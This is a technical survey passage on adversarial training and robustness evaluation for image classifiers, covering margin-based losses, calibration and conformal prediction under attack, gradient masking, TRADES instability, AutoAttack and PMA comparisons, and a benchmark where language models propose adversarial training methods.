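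*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* combines a margin with calibration by asking for only a modest logit gap. It adds the penalty

max(0, 1 − logit margin)²

to the cross-entropy and its KL consistency penalty, which uses random noise and blur. The margin penalty stops at a logit margin of 1, where the true class's probability can be as low as 0.23 with ten classes, so it doesn't itself push confidence towards 1.

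With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the method lowered ECE from 24.57% to 3.13% and raised natural accuracy from 63.41% to 69.23%. Temperature scaling alone reduced the baseline's ECE to 3.42%, so most of the calibration gain doesn't require a new training loss. The robustness tests used corrupted images, not adversarial attacks.

### Training on underconfident examples

Methods that lower confidence under attack can make correct answers too uncertain. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) search for such cases. Their inverse attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

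CE(prediction, true label) + λ · CE(prediction, uniform distribution).

The first term keeps the answer correct and the second lowers its confidence. If the attack could choose the output freely, the true class's probability would be (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). For λ = 5 and ten classes, the true class would get 0.25 and each other class 0.083. In one example, the attack reduced a network's confidence that a photograph showed a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3% without changing the answer.

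Inverse adversarial training then minimises the ordinary classification loss on these inputs, which raises the model's confidence in them. This opposes CCAT, whose target at about a sixth of the budget is the same 0.25 and 0.083. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CCAT was among the methods most sensitive to the inverse attack. Under PGD, CCAT had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, because it lowered confidence on attacked inputs whether or not its predictions were correct.

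Models trained on both ordinary and inverse attacks had about the same robust accuracy under PGD as models trained with standard adversarial training, and they resisted the inverse attack better. The evidence is preliminary because the paper shows these results only as curves, leaves two comparison tables blank and does not report AutoAttack results.

### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies a version that gives each held-out calibration image a score of 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, the threshold Q is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability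 is at least 1 − Q.

If Q is 0.7, a prediction of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) gives a set with the first two classes. Near the boundary, the set often contains both competing classes, so it indicates uncertainty without requiring calibrated probabilities. But the guarantee assumes that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution. An attack that lowers the true class's probability from 0.35 to 0.25 removes that class from the set.

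Qian and Xing attack the calibration images too. This raises their scores, and therefore Q, which makes the prediction sets larger. If the calibration and test attacks have the same strength, the usual guarantee applies again. Since the strength of a future attack is unknown, they accept a range of coverage, such as 87% to 93%, and derive an approximate interval of test-attack strengths that keep coverage within that range. A stronger calibration attack shifts this interval towards stronger test attacks without lengthening it. The interval is longer when the true class's probability changes more slowly with the input.

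Adversarial training made the sets smaller under attack, and therefore more informative. Qian and Xing used only a one-step attack, so their experiments do not show how well coverage holds under stronger attacks.

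## How the methods compare under strong attacks

When the network and training images are the same, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and DyART have robust accuracies within two percentage points of each other under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL-TRADES do worse. Generated training images and larger networks add several times as much robustness as switching between the best losses. Weaker attacks can give a different ranking, because some training methods make these attacks fail without moving the decision boundary.

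### Gradient masking

A network shows gradient masking when its gradients no longer lead attacks to errors that exist within the perturbation budget. Robey and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a ResNet-18 on one-step attacks. At the end of training, it correctly classified 75.43% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 94.22% of images altered by the one-step attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under an attack that raises it does not measure robustness. The network's accuracy was 1.49% under ten-step PGD and zero under APGD.

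Inflated logits are one cause because they make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), this problem led Carlini and Wagner to replace cross-entropy in their C&W attack.

Cross-entropy can mislead an attack even when its gradient is large, because a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one, as in the earlier example for BETA. With the negative logit margin and the ratio loss in AutoAttack, wrong answers always have a higher loss than correct ones, because both losses are below zero for correct answers and at least zero for wrong ones (*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, 2025).

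This can happen even in a linear classifier. Suppose the inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the logits of three classes are −x₂, x₁ and −x₁. At the input (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is the true one. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.8 gets different results from the two objectives:

| The attack maximises | Attacked input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
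| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | No |
| Largest other logit minus the true class's logit | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, 0.57, −0.57 | 0.92 | Yes |

The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the true logit. The margin attack lowers it less but also raises one rival logit, which is enough to change the prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a three-class linear example with the same outcome. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes the general problem as drift, in which the attack lowers the true class's probability without directing it to a particular class. Square Attack avoids drift because its default loss is the logit margin, which always measures the gap between the true class and its nearest rival.

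Steep example weights can produce logits for which this weakness of cross-entropy attacks matters. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to an image that withstands all ten steps of its training attack, so training does little to raise the image's logit margin once it is slightly positive. Suppose the attack ends with a probability of 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of nine rivals. The network still classifies the image correctly, but the logit margin is only 0.75. The cross-entropy gradient has a magnitude of 0.81 on the true logit and 0.09 on each rival logit, so each rival receives a ninth of the upward push, whereas a margin attack puts its whole upward push on one rival. This is consistent with GAIRAT's much lower accuracy under C&W than under PGD, although inflated logits may also contribute.

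### Attacks that use the margin

On ten CIFAR-10 defences from 2018 to 2020, AutoAttack's ratio-loss attack alone lowered accuracy almost as much as all four of its attacks together. Croce and Hein ran this attack against one wrong class at a time and measured accuracies within 0.24 points of those under the full set. Under the cross-entropy attack alone, accuracies were 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than under the full set.

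The BETA attack, which perturbs the input to raise each wrong class's logit above the true class's, agrees closely with AutoAttack. On nine strong published models, Robey and colleagues found that 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack, which ran for 100 steps with five restarts. Targeted APGD with 30 steps was at least as close to AutoAttack on all nine. The agreement therefore seems to come from attacking every wrong class with a margin-type loss, which BETA and targeted APGD both do.

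The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between training methods. In the same team's ResNet-18 experiments, TRADES beat standard adversarial training by 1.9 points under 40-step PGD and by 0.7 points under 10-step BETA, but trailed it by 1.0 point under APGD.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the probability margin instead. Their probability margin attack (PMA) maximises p_max − p_y, where p_max is the largest wrong-class probability. The gradient of this difference is

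p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max).

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy attack, and the second targets the strongest rival class. An attack on the logit margin weights them equally. PMA gives most of the weight to the first part while the true class is much more probable than the rival, and shifts weight to the second as their probabilities get closer. The first 25 of its 100 steps optimise only one of the two probabilities in the objective, and the rest optimise their difference.

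The team tested PMA on 29 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Each model's accuracy under PMA was within 0.4 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and PMA took about 3% as long to run. The table shows the three strongest CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first two are large residual networks, and the third is a mixture of classifiers.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, logit margin (%) | PMA (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
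|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 71.94 | 71.10 | 71.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60 | 71.56 | 70.67 | 70.70 |
| Mixture | 74.96 | 69.52 | 68.43 | 68.06 |

The mixture ranks first under the cross-entropy attack and third under the other attacks. AutoAttack also overestimates the mixture's robustness more than that of the other nine CIFAR-10 models. When Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks, accuracy fell 0.99 points below the AutoAttack figure for the mixture and 0.07 to 0.18 points below it for the other nine.

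PMA doesn't solve the problem of inflated logits. With two classes, the size of its gradient with respect to the true logit is 2p_y(1 − p_y), which vanishes as p_y approaches 1, just as the cross-entropy gradient does, while the gradient of the logit margin stays at 1. PMA's good results come from adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident, so they don't show that it would work on a network with very large logits.

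Robust accuracy also depends on the test images. Xie and colleagues found that, for the five leading ImageNet models, more than 59% of predictions stayed the same under PMA on ImageNet's test images, but less than 19% did on a million captioned images from the web. The two collections differ in content, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar images.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

TRADES can also mask gradients, but only in some training runs. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same ResNet-18 with different random seeds. They classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. PGD uses the network's gradients and Square Attack doesn't, so such a gap suggests that the gradients are misleading.

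The table gives the number of unstable runs at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Dataset | Batch size | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A weak penalty, small batches, many classes and a high learning rate all make instability more likely. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 128 and β = 3, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of unstable runs from ten to none.

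On CIFAR-100, with β = 3 and batches of 256, unstable runs averaged higher accuracy than stable ones under PGD (27.63% compared with 24.40%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (12.92% compared with 20.09%). A researcher who picked the best of several runs by PGD accuracy would therefore tend to pick an unstable one.

Li, Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty. The training attack is designed to increase the same divergence that the weight update reduces, so the network can reduce the penalty by making the divergence hard for gradient steps to increase. In one unstable run, training accuracy on attacked images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as also happened in the network trained on one-step attacks. The gradient of the KL term also jumped in several batches, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady.

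They detect the problem during training with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition:

ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the attacked input x′. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. In the linear example with weights (3, 4) and a budget of 0.5, it is zero once PGD reaches the corner (0.5, 0). A large value means that the attack has not converged.

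Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. For the others, the team added random noise to the images in the first ten batches after the value crossed a threshold. The treated runs averaged 24.50% under PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the stable runs.

Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline on tasks with several classes. Their results support a narrower warning about small values of β and datasets with many classes. None of the six runs on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 was unstable. Teymourian and colleagues, like many others, use this setting.

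### A controlled comparison from 2023

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu and colleagues compared DyART with seven other methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method, using no additional images, and tested every model with AutoAttack. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best robust accuracy at 8/255.

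| Training | Natural (%) | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65 | 53.20 ± 0.16 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 54.28 ± 0.19 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MART | 83.37 | 52.91 ± 0.24 | 35.16 | 18.80 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 53.92 ± 0.17 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 50.14 ± 0.29 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 44.02 ± 0.33 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
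| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 38.16 ± 0.32 | 19.01 | 7.55 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 54.69 ± 0.14 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

AWP adds small adversarial changes to the network's weights as well as to the images. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

At 8/255, DyART leads TRADES by 0.41 points, a little over twice the spread of either method. Its lead in natural accuracy is larger, at 2.6 points. TRADES leads by 0.9 points at 12/255 and 0.8 at 16/255, also well outside the spread. MMA and GAIRAT trail DyART by about 11 and 17 points, gaps far too large to be due to chance.

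TRADES's lead at large budgets depends on DyART's settings. In the main comparison, DyART penalises only examples within 16/255 of the boundary. With a threshold of 20/255 and a constant slope, its robust accuracy was 54.82% at 8/255, 38.47% at 12/255 and 24.80% at 16/255, ahead of TRADES at all three. Its natural accuracy was 82.23%, slightly below TRADES's. The comparison at the larger budgets is uneven because TRADES used a training budget of only 8/255.

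The alternative settings also test DyART's central idea, which is to prioritise the smallest margins. With the original threshold but a constant slope, the loss gives equal weight to increasing the margin of every example within 16/255 of the boundary. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78%, compared with 54.69% for the version that prioritises small margins. MMA's hinge loss also has a constant slope, so DyART's lead of more than ten points over MMA can't come from the shape of the loss. The remaining differences between the methods include the margin gradient, the boundary search and the treatment of misclassified images.

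Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with group normalisation, a different way of rescaling signals inside the network, and with half as many passes over the data. Accuracy at 8/255 fell to 50.03% for DyART, 49.29% for TRADES and 46.27% for standard adversarial training. DyART stayed ahead, but the new set-up lowered the accuracy of these three methods by between 4.7 and 6.9 points, far more than the gap between DyART and TRADES. MAIL-TRADES also moved from 3.1 points behind standard adversarial training to 2.4 points ahead of it.

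DyART was also ahead on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18. It reached 49.71% natural accuracy and 18.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 45.51% and 17.79% for MART, the next most robust method.

DyART's boundary search slows training. On one graphics card, an update took 1,171 milliseconds with the usual 20 search steps, compared with 573 for TRADES and 531 for standard adversarial training.

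### The contributions of data, model size and loss

DyART's robust accuracy rose from 54.69% to 63.89% when Xu and colleagues added ten million images from a generative model and trained for six times as many epochs. This 9.2-point gain is more than 20 times DyART's lead over TRADES. At a perturbation size of 16/255, robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. Natural accuracy rose to 93.69%.

The CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues took from RobustBench in 2024 allow two further comparisons. The following table compares these results, all under AutoAttack at 8/255.

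| Change | Held fixed | Robust accuracy, before → after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES to DyART | WideResNet-28-10, no extra images | 54.28 → 54.69 | 0.4 |
| KL to decoupled KL | WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 67.31 → 67.75 | 0.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | Training recipe with generated images | 67.31 → 70.70 | 3.4 |
| Ten million generated images and longer training | DyART, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.69 → 63.89 | 9.2 |

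The larger network has 70 layers instead of 28 and is 1.6 times as wide. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the larger network added 3.9 points and the decoupled KL loss added 0.4.

DyART's lead over TRADES may not hold when both use generated images. The earlier KL recipe reached 67.31% with the same architecture, 3.4 points more than DyART. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Xu and colleagues point out that the KL recipe used more training passes, a higher initial learning rate and possibly larger batches, and that they did not tune DyART for the extra data.

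The leaderboard fixes only the test images, the attack and the budget. Four of the ten leading CIFAR-10 models in Xie and colleagues' selection use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, but their robust accuracies range from 65.89% to 70.70% because their training recipes differ. Only one of the ten, the decoupled KL model, comes from a paper that mainly proposes a new training loss. None comes from the papers that introduced MMA, DyART, GAIRAT or MAIL.

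The differences between losses were also small in more recent tests without extra data. RAAT, from 2026, was 0.3 points more robust than TRADES on CIFAR-10.

### Training methods written by language models

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 research tasks, each of which lets a language model change one part of a machine-learning system. In one task, the models had to invent a better adversarial training method. They could rewrite the training attack and the training loss, while the network architectures, data, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks stayed fixed. The human baselines were ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AWP, and the tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

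Five models took part, and only GPT-5.4 used the logit margin explicitly. Its attack maximises the cross-entropy plus a term that grows as the strongest rival's logit approaches and passes the true class's. The training loss includes a similar margin term at the attacked input. It multiplies the terms at the attacked input by the weight

0.35 + 0.65 · max( 1 − p_y, sigmoid(−m) ),

where p_y and m are the true class's probability and the logit margin on the clean image. With two classes, the weight is 0.38 for an image with p_y = 0.95 and 0.81 for one with p_y = 0.3. These weights are much less steep than GAIRAT's, so confident images still influence training. The experts who reviewed the submissions called the method the most distinctive of the five.

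On photographs, the margin-aware method was less robust than one by Qwen 3.6 Plus, which did best of the five on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worst on the digits. Lyu and colleagues score each result on a scale where the weakest human baseline gets 0 and the strongest gets 50. Across the eight trustworthy-learning tasks, including this one, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, the highest of the five models, while the best human methods averaged 45.6. GPT-5.4's average also covers tasks on privacy and on making models forget data, so it is only indirect evidence about the margin-aware method.

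Qwen's loss is close to the previously published ARoW loss. Two of its terms, the clean cross-entropy and the KL divergence multiplied by 6 · (1 − p_y(x′)), match ARoW with λ = 3 except for the label smoothing. Its only other term is the cross-entropy at the attacked input, multiplied by 1 − p_y(x′). Lyu and colleagues found this typical of the benchmark, where models mostly recombined known components and rarely introduced new mechanisms.
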